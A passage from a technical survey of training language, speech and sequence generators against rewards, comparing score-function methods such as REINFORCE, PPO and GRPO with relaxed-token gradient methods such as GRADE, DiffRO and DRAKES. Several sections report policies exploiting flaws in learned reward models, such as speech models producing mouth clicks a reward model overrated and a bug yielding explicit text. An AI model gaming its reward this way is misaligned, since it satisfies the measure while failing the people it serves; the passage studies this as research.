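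The comparison also favours the gradient methods because they took three gradient steps per token, which roughly halved the generation speed. With one step, EntRGi ran as fast as drawing four samples without a gradient. Its best reward was then slightly lower than that of sampling with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model (1.77 against 1.89) and slightly higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter one (2.64 against 2.49).

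Guidance still worked when the vocabularies only partly matched. About half the tokens of LLaDA, another diffusion model, differ from those in the reward models' tokenizers. Tejaswi and colleagues set the embeddings of the unmatched tokens to zero, so those tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. EntRGi still raised the best reward on RewardBench 2 from 5.34 to 6.40 with a reward model based on Llama. A shared vocabulary is therefore a less strict requirement than it first appears, at least for steering.

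More gradient steps eventually stopped helping. Going from three steps to four with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model raised the best reward on JudgeBench from 2.72 to 2.98 but lowered the judge's score from 4.03 to 3.95. Tejaswi and colleagues describe a collapse in the judge's scores beyond four steps and attribute it to overoptimisation, but the changes are less than a tenth of a point on most tests.

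They also trained the diffusion models to imitate their own guided responses, so the models benefit from the reward gradient without backpropagating the reward into their weights. After the same number of training steps, this gave higher rewards than a version of GRPO for diffusion models, by up to 70% in one setting. It was faster in elapsed time in only one of four settings, because every guided response requires repeated backward passes through the reward model.

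## Why pretraining and the KL penalty made score-function training workable

Score-function training avoids the run-time backward passes that steering needs, but for several years the evidence suggested that its gradient was too noisy to be much use on text. That changed when developers started from much better language models and penalised the policy for moving away from them.

### The early record

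Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used REINFORCE to train small networks directly on BLEU and ROUGE. They could never get networks with random initial weights to converge in a reasonable time, which they attribute to the number of possible outputs. A random model spreads its probability about evenly over the roughly 10,000 words in its vocabulary at every step, while a model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. For a ten-word headline, training therefore cuts the effective number of alternatives from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$.

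Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary likelihood training. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sequence, keeps the likelihood loss on the rest, and moves the boundary back a few words at a time until REINFORCE covers everything. This raised ROUGE-2 on headlines from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. They also tried a differentiable alternative, which fed the network a weighted mixture of its most likely words and backpropagated through the whole chain. It scored 12.8 and 17.8, about the same as ordinary training. (That method still trained on the likelihood of the next reference word, so it was not a test of reward gradients.)

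Later results were mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, got competitive results on large translation tasks but described the training as unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that researchers had trouble using reinforcement learning to improve on the stronger recent systems, and that one team's BLEU gains did not show up in human evaluation.

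Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward mattered. Their translation model's BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 when every translation received a reward of 1. A constant reward carries no information, and its exact gradient is zero. But without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whatever the model sampled, which is usually a token it already favoured. Most individual updates therefore concentrate the probabilities further. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature, which Caccia and colleagues had found to improve quality scores by itself.

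Choshen and colleagues also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from a real translation model's logits. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the other tokens in the initial top ten, and 0 for the rest. After 100,000 updates, the best token had become the most likely one only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the reference word was not ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

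Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, they continued training a model on data it had already learned from, as Choshen and colleagues had done. In the other, they adapted a model to a new domain. These are the BLEU scores:

| Training | Same data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
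| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |

The reward clearly mattered when the model had something left to learn. The baseline nearly doubled the gain in the new domain, probably because it lets updates make bad samples less likely. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that the starting point is essential, and say that all their methods would fail from random weights because every sampled translation would earn zero reward.

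### Training on human preferences

Ziegler and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. For the style tasks, they sampled two million continuations in batches of 1,024, scored them with the reward model and updated the policy using PPO. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarising went less well, with the model learning mostly to copy. On news articles, it copied whole sentences 98% of the time.

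Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and trained them with supervised learning to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts before applying PPO. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only the supervised training. The reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model.

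Both teams included the KL penalty to keep the policy's output varied, so that the policy keeps exploring, and to keep that output similar to the text on which the reward model was trained. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

An accident showed how well the penalty did that job. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. The bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips evidently cancelled out for the penalty, because the model still wrote fluent English, but overnight it learned to write the sexually explicit text that people had rated worst.

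### What a pretrained start changes

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that the old reports of excessive noise came from models with random or weak starting weights. In a pretrained model, a few tokens carry most of the probability at each step. The effect on the noise is easy to calculate. For a sampled token, the average squared length of $\nabla \log p$ with respect to the logits is

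$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is almost exactly 1 for an even choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, and 0.02 for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the reward varies about as much in both cases, the nearly certain token adds one-fiftieth as much noise. Text from a good language model contains many nearly certain tokens, such as the end of a familiar phrase, so most of the noise comes from the places where the model is uncertain.

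A pretrained model's samples are also good enough that some earn higher rewards than others. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, sixteen attempts will contain about three successes, and the update can make those more likely and the failures less likely. A randomly initialized model would fail all sixteen times, and equal rewards give no basis for making one attempt more likely than another.

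Finally, a model that is already good needs only small changes. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's limit on update size took effect less than 5% of the time on average.

Score-function training doesn't strictly require pretraining, since ScratchGAN learned from random weights using REINFORCE. But ScratchGAN relied on a reward after every token and heavy discounting of later rewards, and neither works with a reward model that gives one score at the end of a response.

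### PPO, leave-one-out baselines and GRPO

PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples. After the first update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so PPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. It then limits that ratio by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

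where $A$ is the *advantage*, the reward minus a baseline. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token stops gaining from a batch once its probability has risen by 20%.

The baseline comes from a *value network*, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. PPO can also replace some of the actual reward with these predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much PPO replaces, and at $\lambda = 1$ it replaces none.

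Ahmadian and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered it, so the bias did more harm than the noise. Switching off the clipping did no harm either. They then dropped the value network and treated the whole response as one action, using either a running average of past rewards as the baseline or the leave-one-out mean of the other responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged the results against reference texts, for summaries of Reddit posts and for replies in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic:

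| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO's baseline, $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Leave-one-out, 2 responses | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Leave-one-out, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The size of PPO's deficit is uncertain. On Llama its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for the leave-one-out method with four responses per prompt, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong, and more tuning might fix it. The leave-one-out method also spends more time sampling, because it needs several responses to each prompt. But the table shows that a plain score-function gradient with a simple baseline is enough to train a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, which most readers of the translation papers would not have expected.

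GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value network with a comparison among responses to the same prompt. In its original form, it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For four responses with rewards of 8, 9, 9 and 10, the leave-one-out advantages are −1.33, 0, 0 and 1.33, and GRPO's are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the rewards were 8.99, 9, 9 and 9.01, the leave-one-out advantages would shrink to ±0.013 while GRPO's would stay at ±1.41. Lambert also notes that GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

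### When the rewards hardly vary

A good baseline reduces noise, but there also has to be a gradient to estimate. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a single prompt, with rewards between −1 and 1, the exact gradient of the average reward $J$ satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}.$$

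Here $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits can respond to changes in the weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If $\sigma$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100, no matter how low the average reward is.

This follows from the exact gradient on a logit in the three-token example, $p_i(r_i - J)$. Suppose one response has a probability of one in a million and earns 1, while all others earn 0. The gradient on that response's logit is about 0.000001. If a person supplied the same response as an example to imitate, the gradient of its log-probability on that logit would be $1 - p_i$, which is nearly 1.

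Because this is the exact gradient, drawing more samples doesn't make it larger. An exact pathwise gradient would be equally small if one existed for text, since it would estimate the same quantity. The relaxed gradients have the same problem. The straight-through formula also multiplies by $p_i$, so it gives almost no gradient to a token that the policy almost never writes, unless the reward's slope is very large.

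Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets and found many in three of them. In one of the three, the task is to answer questions about a passage, and in another it is to describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its responses earned about the same low reward. PPO changed the reward on those prompts much less than on others. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not solve the problem, but a short supervised stage did. On some datasets, supervised training on examples for 1% of the prompts was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on examples for all of them. This helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues' supervised stage was useful, and suggests that such a stage can often be much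 smaller.

A reward model can cause the same problem. The main theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. Developers usually judge reward models by their accuracy at ranking pairs of responses, which doesn't measure variance. Rewards of 0.501, 0.499 and 0.5 rank the three tokens the same way as 1, 0 and 0.5, but the gradient is 500 times smaller.

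Rescaling would fix that example, but it would not help if the reward model gave widely different scores to texts the policy never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it does write. Policies can therefore learn at different speeds from the same reward model. The paper proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow compared with training with a very inaccurate one, though the proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate logit for every possible response. Experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters support the general pattern.

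GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which helps when the differences in reward are small but magnifies any errors in the reward model just as much. This can't help when every response in a group gets the same reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 98.4% of groups of sixteen responses contain only failures and contribute nothing.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the destination of training as well as its path. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With it, the best policy for a given prompt is

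$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Ziegler and colleagues state this result, and the proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Put this into the objective, which is the average of $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ over responses from $\pi$. The reference probabilities cancel and leave

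$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

For the three tokens with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 1/3, the best policies are:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
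| 1 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also implies that two texts are equally likely under $\pi^*$ when their rewards differ by $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a text that is $10^{20}$ times less likely than another under the reference model needs $0.1 \times \ln 10^{20} \approx 4.6$ more reward to be equally likely under $\pi^*$. They scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's samples, so this is a large but not impossible advantage. With the $\beta$ of 0.03 that they used for Reddit posts, 1.4 would be enough.

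A factor of $10^{20}$ accumulates over all the tokens in a response, so the change per token is much smaller. In a summary of 75 tokens, each token is on average a little over half as likely. In a response of 1,000 tokens, each would be on average about 4.5% less likely. The same $\beta$ therefore allows much less change per token in a long response, unless the reward grows with length too.

In practice, training doesn't exactly reach this optimum. For a smaller model, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by sampling many texts from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on two million samples, PPO's policies earned significantly less reward than this estimate at the same divergence, though longer training largely closed the gap.

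### Training without the penalty

Ahmadian and colleagues call the KL penalty crucial when the reward comes from a reward model, because text becomes less coherent without it. Yet many recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards omit the penalty. One of the original reasons for it is weaker there, because a program that compares an answer with a known answer doesn't become less reliable when the surrounding text is unusual, although it may still misjudge some answers.

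Without the penalty, the factor $p_i$ in the gradient is mainly what keeps a model near its starting point. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse its effect for a simplified policy and exact gradients. They prove that training on two reward functions that differ only on responses that are very unlikely at the start produces policies that stay close to each other. A high reward for a text the model would practically never write therefore has almost no effect. This protection is temporary, because the longer training lasts, the Exponentially smaller the initial probability of those responses must be.

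With right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient also shrinks as the model improves. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the gradient on success is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to 0.01 at 99%. Once every response in a group is correct, the update is zero. A reward model's score can often keep rising, so training continues to move the policy. Small learning rates and a limited number of updates further restrict how far the policy moves. PPO's clipping also restricts movement, but only within each batch, so many small steps can still add up to a large change.

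None of these pulls the model back once it has moved or preserves its variety as the penalty does. Suppose a model gives one correct response to a problem with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the ratio between the correct responses at exactly 3 to 1, because they earn the same reward. Without the penalty, the first response's logit initially rises three times as fast as the second's, because the first response is three times as likely. If each response has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient in small steps, the ratio reaches about 24 to 1 by the time the model is right 99% of the time.

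The same factor can hold back learning. If a mediocre response earns 0.5 and has probability 0.3, the best response earns 1 and has probability 0.001, and all other responses earn 0, the mediocre response's logit rises about 120 times as fast as the best one's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. Their experiments also show that partial credit can hurt when the initial model is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Choshen and colleagues' simulation had this structure, with a reward of 1 for the likely tokens and 2 for the best one. The problem is rarer with a stronger pretrained model, because the best response is more often one it already writes.

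## Fine-tuning generators by backpropagation through relaxed tokens

After score-function training had become standard, a few researchers returned to the pathwise gradient to fine-tune pretrained generators. The most direct challenge to the usual RLHF methods is GRADE, which Nel proposed in December 2025 as a replacement for PPO and REINFORCE. There is better evidence that similar methods work for speech, DNA and proteins than for ordinary text.

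### GRADE

The recommended version of GRADE uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax at every step:

1. Run the language model on the text so far and keep only the 256 most likely next tokens.
2. Add Gumbel noise to their logits and compute the mixture $\tilde y$.
3. Form $y = y_{\text{hard}} - \mathrm{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y$. Here $y_{\text{hard}}$ is the one-hot vector of the mixture's largest entry, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant. The value of $y$ is therefore a real token, but its derivative is the mixture's.
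4. Multiply $y$ by the embedding table and feed the result back into the language model.
5. After the last token, multiply every $y$ by the reward model's embedding table and compute the reward.
6. Subtract the KL penalty and backpropagate through the reward model and all the generation steps.

A plain version skips step 3 and passes on the mixtures themselves.

Nel tested both versions on continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The generator was Qwen3-4B with a small set of trainable weights added. The reward model had the same architecture and vocabulary, with a sentiment classifier trained on 5,000 reviews. Each prompt was the first sentence or two of a review, and each continuation had at most 64 tokens. Training took 250 updates of 16 continuations each. Nel then tested the models on prompts from 25,000 other reviews:

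| Method | Test reward | Reward late in training | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, straight-through | 0.763 | about 0.75 | about 10–12 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | about 0.55 | near 0 |
| GRADE, plain | 0.590 | about 0.35 | not stated |
| PPO | 0.510 | about 0.5 | falling |

The plain version's gradients exploded, with norms sometimes above 200. It also earned much less during training, when the classifier received mixtures, than in the test, when it received real text. The mixtures were probably very blurred. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, at about 1.82. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and the other 255 share the rest equally. Leaving out the noise, a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling, so the likely token makes up only 16% of the mixture. (Real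 probabilities are less even, which makes the effect smaller.)

The straight-through version gives the classifier real tokens, but its derivatives still come from the relaxed mixtures of tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues call the distance between the real token's embedding and the mixture's embedding the approximation error, which would usually have been large here.

### Problems with the comparison

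The winning model moved much further from the original than the REINFORCE model did, so its higher reward is not surprising. All the methods used a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, so a KL divergence of 10 to 12 gives a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2, which is larger than the reward of 0.763. If the reward is the classifier's probability of a positive review, it can't be negative, so the original model, which has no penalty, scores higher on the paper's objective than the winning model. An accurate gradient would have moved the winning model back toward the original, so either the relaxed gradient was badly biased or the penalty did not work as described.

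Positive sentiment doesn't require such a large divergence from the original model either. If the original model writes a positive continuation with probability $q$, making every continuation positive takes a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/q)$. For a prompt that it continues positively 1% of the time, this is 4.6. Most of the divergence must therefore have come from other changes to the text. The evaluation wouldn't detect whether these were harmful, because its only measure of success is the score of the classifier that supplied the gradient. Testing on unseen reviews shows that the score holds up for new prompts, but not that people would find the continuations positive, or even readable.

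The score-function methods also trained on only 4,000 continuations in total, compared with two million in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues. Because REINFORCE stayed so close to the original model, its score of 0.617 may be roughly Qwen3-4B's score before fine-tuning, which Nel doesn't report. If so, PPO lowered the score to 0.510, which suggests poor settings, especially as every method used the same learning rate. The reported significance tests compare training rewards near the end of each run, so they don't measure how much results would vary between runs.

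Nel credits the result to low variance. The straight-through gradient had a standard deviation of 0.003 (the results table labels it variance), compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. But halving a gradient also halves its standard deviation, so the lower figure doesn't show that the gradient was more accurate. Straight-through gradients can shrink along a chain of tokens, as they did in the earlier copying example. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, so a tiny gradient can still produce large updates.

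The paper also states, with a proof sketch, that under mild conditions a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has higher variance than a REINFORCE gradient. This can't be true in general, because the Gumbel-softmax had the higher variance in the earlier two-token example at a temperature of 0.1. According to the paper's next proposition, the variance increases as the temperature falls, and the paper's own plain version had a gradient spread of 68.44, over a thousand times that of REINFORCE. *VGAS* (2026), a study of steering diffusion models, describes the gradient from a single straight-through Gumbel-softmax draw as biased and high in variance, but score-function estimates as noisier still.

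GRADE shows that backpropagating a reward through 64 tokens generated by a 4-billion-parameter model can raise the score being optimised, but not that this produces better text than a well-tuned score-function method. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a larger test.

### Speech tokens

The evidence is better for speech. Many text-to-speech systems contain a language model that converts text into *speech tokens*, which are discrete codes for short stretches of sound. Two other networks then turn the tokens into audio. Running these networks for every training sample takes a lot of computation.

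Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, avoid this with a method called DiffRO. They train a speech recogniser that takes speech tokens instead of audio, and the reward is the log-probability it gives to the text the system was supposed to read. The gradient passes from the recogniser to the language model through the Gumbel-softmax. The tokens retain most of the information the recogniser needs. The recogniser got 7.70% of words wrong on Chinese speech, compared with 7.59% for a similar one that takes audio, though the difference was larger in English (11.3% against 8.67%).

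Gao, Du and Zhang, who work at Alibaba, applied DiffRO to the company's CosyVoice 2, whose language model has 0.5 billion parameters. They compared it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse samples. For DPO, they generated five readings of each text and chose the pair by word errors and similarity to the speaker's voice. Separate recognisers then transcribed the finished audio. These are the percentages of words they got wrong:

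| Model | Chinese | English | Hard sentences | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 1.56 | 2.75 | 6.91 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| With DiffRO | 0.78 | 1.89 | 5.58 | 6.36 | 5.41 |
| Fine-tuned on five speakers | 1.50 | 4.26 | 7.90 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 6.74 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
| Fine-tuned, with DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 5.83 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

Unlike the GRADE experiment, this one evaluated the final product with networks that were not used in training. Alibaba also adopted the method. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) describes using DiffRO, with a KL penalty, in the last stage of training a larger speech system.

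Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, compared DiffRO directly with GRPO on the same CosyVoice 2 model:

| Training | Word errors, Chinese | Word errors, English | Voice similarity, Chinese | Voice similarity, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28% | 6.07% | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| GRPO | 3.71% | 5.97% | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42% | 5.69% | 77.0 | 70.0 |
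| Both | 3.78% | 6.24% | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Both, filtered | 3.38% | 5.40% | 76.7 | 70.0 |

DiffRO made fewer word errors than GRPO but preserved the speaker's voice slightly less well. GRPO also got worse quickly after about 1,500 updates, while DiffRO remained stable. Adding the two methods together worked badly because some samples repeated tokens without stopping, and the reward's gradient on those samples was harmful. The filtered version applies DiffRO only to samples with above-average rewards, so it uses GRPO's comparison between samples to select good ones and the reward's gradient to improve them.

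This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two gradients on a pretrained generator that writes one token at a time, and the pathwise gradient did better on the main measure. However, GRPO's reward was recognition accuracy, while DiffRO's was the log-probability of the correct text, which also distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. A score-function method could use that log-probability too, so some of the difference in results may come from the reward rather than the gradient.

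DiffRO has worked less well for qualities that are harder to define than correct pronunciation. Gao, Du and Zhang used it to try to produce speech with a quality rating of 2 out of 5. DiffRO lowered the reward model's rating of the tokens from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate model's rating of the audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. They explain that the networks that turn the tokens into audio were trained on clean recordings and removed the noise encoded in the tokens.

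Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, used DiffRO to make speech more emotional. Listeners' ratings of emotion rose from 3.52 out of 5 with ordinary fine-tuning to 3.65, but naturalness fell from 3.72 to 3.61, a difference within the margin of error. The model had learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that the reward model scored highly. Training against a more robust reward model raised both ratings, to 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that a direct gradient amplifies a reward model's flaws, but they did not train a score-function model for comparison.

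*HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team mostly from outside Alibaba, trained the CosyVoice 2 language model with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax and lowered the temperature in three stages, from 2 to 1 to 0.8. The word error rate fell from 5.42% after ordinary fine-tuning to 4.02%, and a measure of emotional similarity to real recordings rose from 0.641 to 0.672. Outside models computed both figures from the finished audio. Rewards in the usual sense account for only part of the improvement, because the first stage trained the model to match recorded speech frame by frame, and that stage alone lowered the word error rate to 4.85%. Nie and colleagues built their own version of DiffRO for comparison because, they report, the official code is not public.

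### DNA and proteins

Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, applied the Gumbel-softmax to biological sequences. Their method, DRAKES, fine-tunes a diffusion model, which fills in a blank sequence over many steps. DRAKES passes a relaxed version of the whole sequence from step to step, then backpropagates the reward through the last part of this process. At the final step it uses the straight-through version, because the reward model was trained on one-hot input and gave better results with it.

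One task was to design *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene, for a line of human liver cells. Each sequence had 200 bases. The reward was a network's prediction of activity, trained on laboratory measurements. A second network, trained on different chromosomes, predicted activity for the evaluation. A third, trained on another kind of data, predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active enhancers should be. The last column below measures how closely the frequencies of three-base patterns match those in the most active real sequences:

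| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| Best guided-sampling method | 4.64 | 45.3% | 0.85 |
| Training on activity labels | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.75 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.31 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.89 |

Without the KL penalty, predicted activity was highest, but the sequences looked much less like real enhancers. The second activity predictor did not reveal this problem. Wang, Uehara and colleagues attribute that failure to similar regions on different chromosomes, which make the two predictors alike.

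The other task was to write a stable protein sequence that folds into a given shape. The original model succeeded 34.4% of the time, the best guided-sampling method 63.6% and DRAKES 78.6%. When DRAKES was trained without the KL penalty, all its sequences were predicted to be stable, but only 34.1% were predicted to fold into the right shape. All these results are based on predictions from other networks, with some support from physical simulations. The paper reports no laboratory tests of the new sequences.

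The enhancer experiments also show that a longer gradient path can make training worse, even though it uses more information in principle. The generator took 128 steps, and DRAKES normally backpropagated through 50 of them. Extending this to 75 lowered predicted activity to 4.61, the share of accessible sequences to 52.8% and the pattern correlation to 0.24. Reducing it to 25 raised predicted activity to 6.17 and the accessible share to 95.9%, but lowered the correlation to 0.57.

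Wang, Uehara and colleagues also tried DRAKES on text. A diffusion language model with 130 million parameters generated 20 tokens at a time, and the reward came from a toxicity classifier. DRAKES raised the average score from 7.00 to 10.04, slightly above the 9.82 of the best guided-sampling method. But as with GRADE, the only evaluation came from the classifier that supplied the reward. None of the DRAKES experiments included a score-function method, so they don't show which gradient works better.

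### Story endings

Girard and Piccardi used relaxed tokens to train a 406-million-parameter model to rewrite story endings, which average about 50 tokens. In one example, a girl named Julie scores the winning goal. The program then changes an earlier event so that she is watching from the stands, and the model has to adjust the ending with as few changes as possible.

The reward is BARTScore, which here is the average log-probability that a frozen network gives to the words of a human-written ending after reading the model's ending. The generator passes soft tokens with added Gumbel noise to this network. Girard and Piccardi compared this with likelihood training and with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which trains the model to prefer the edited ending to the original one:

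| Training | BARTScore | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −1.710 | 60.9 | 34.5 |
| CPO, best setting on these scores | −1.709 | 60.2 | 34.8 |
| Relaxed tokens | −1.683 | 61.5 | 35.5 |

The gains are small, but they also appear in ROUGE-L and BLEU, which the model was not trained to optimise. But all three scores compare the output with the same human endings, and there were no human ratings. On a version of BARTScore that also rewards differences from the original ending, two of the three reported CPO settings scored higher than the best relaxed-token model (−2.757 and −2.762, compared with −2.813). Girard and Piccardi reject score-function training as unstable and slow, but they didn't test it.

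### Why these tasks suit the method

In all of these cases the reward was already a network, and matching its vocabulary to the generator's took little work. DNA has only four letters, and for speech the researchers built a recogniser around the generator's own tokens, which also meant they didn't have to synthesise audio during training. The generators were also small, most with about half a billion parameters or fewer. GRADE used a generator with 4 billion parameters but trained only a small set of added weights.

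The gradient paths were also shorter than they appear. DRAKES cut its path deliberately. In the formulas of both DiffRO papers, the model predicts each relaxed token from earlier tokens that are not relaxed. If the code follows the formulas, the gradient goes directly from the recogniser to each token's logits and never passes between generation steps, so errors can't multiply from step to step. The program could then process all the tokens in parallel. This ignores a token's effect on later tokens, but that may matter less in speech, where the text already determines which words come next. In GRADE, by contrast, the gradient passes through every earlier step, which may be why it needed such short responses.

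A speech system also has a narrower task than a chatbot. It must say particular words, and a recogniser can check fairly reliably whether it did. Gao, Du and Zhang add that different readings of the same text often sound so alike that they are hard to rank. This is a problem for score-function methods, which learn from differences between samples, but a relaxed gradient can indicate how to improve a single reading.

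A general assistant may write thousands of tokens in response to a prompt with many good answers, and its reward may come from a program or from a judge that writes out its reasoning. Nel accepts that PPO may remain preferable when the reward requires discrete text or uses another vocabulary.

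## Does sampling discrete tokens slow exploitation of the reward model?

Training with a relaxed gradient has sometimes raised a reward model's score in ways nobody wanted, such as the mouth clicks in emotional speech trained with DiffRO. This suggests an argument in favour of the score-function gradient, which makes less use of the reward model and so may take longer to exploit its mistakes:

1. Following a learned evaluator's gradient quickly finds inputs that it scores too highly.
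2. Score-function training uses only the scores of texts that the policy already writes.
3. It therefore reaches the overrated texts late, or never.
4. So training through discrete tokens gives some protection against exploitation.

The argument that sampling discrete tokens slows exploitation is mostly informal. Wang, Gao and colleagues, who found the mouth clicks, made a similar argument without testing a score-function model. Branwen accepted much of the same reasoning but saw faster exploitation as an advantage, because he wanted adversarial examples that he could rate and use to retrain the reward model. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, he expects gradient ascent to find several at a time, whereas his PPO runs took up to a day and typically ended in just one.

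The conclusion is also doubtful because discreteness is only one of several features of ordinary RLHF that might keep the policy away from text the reward model overrates. The others are the score-function gradient, the pretrained model the policy starts from, and the KL penalty that usually keeps the policy close to that model.

### How quickly a gradient finds overrated text

The evidence that gradients find inputs that a model scores too highly is strongest for images. For text, the evidence depends on whether the search can move to points that don't correspond to real tokens. When Kumar and colleagues skipped the projection step that prevents this, they got mostly garbled text.

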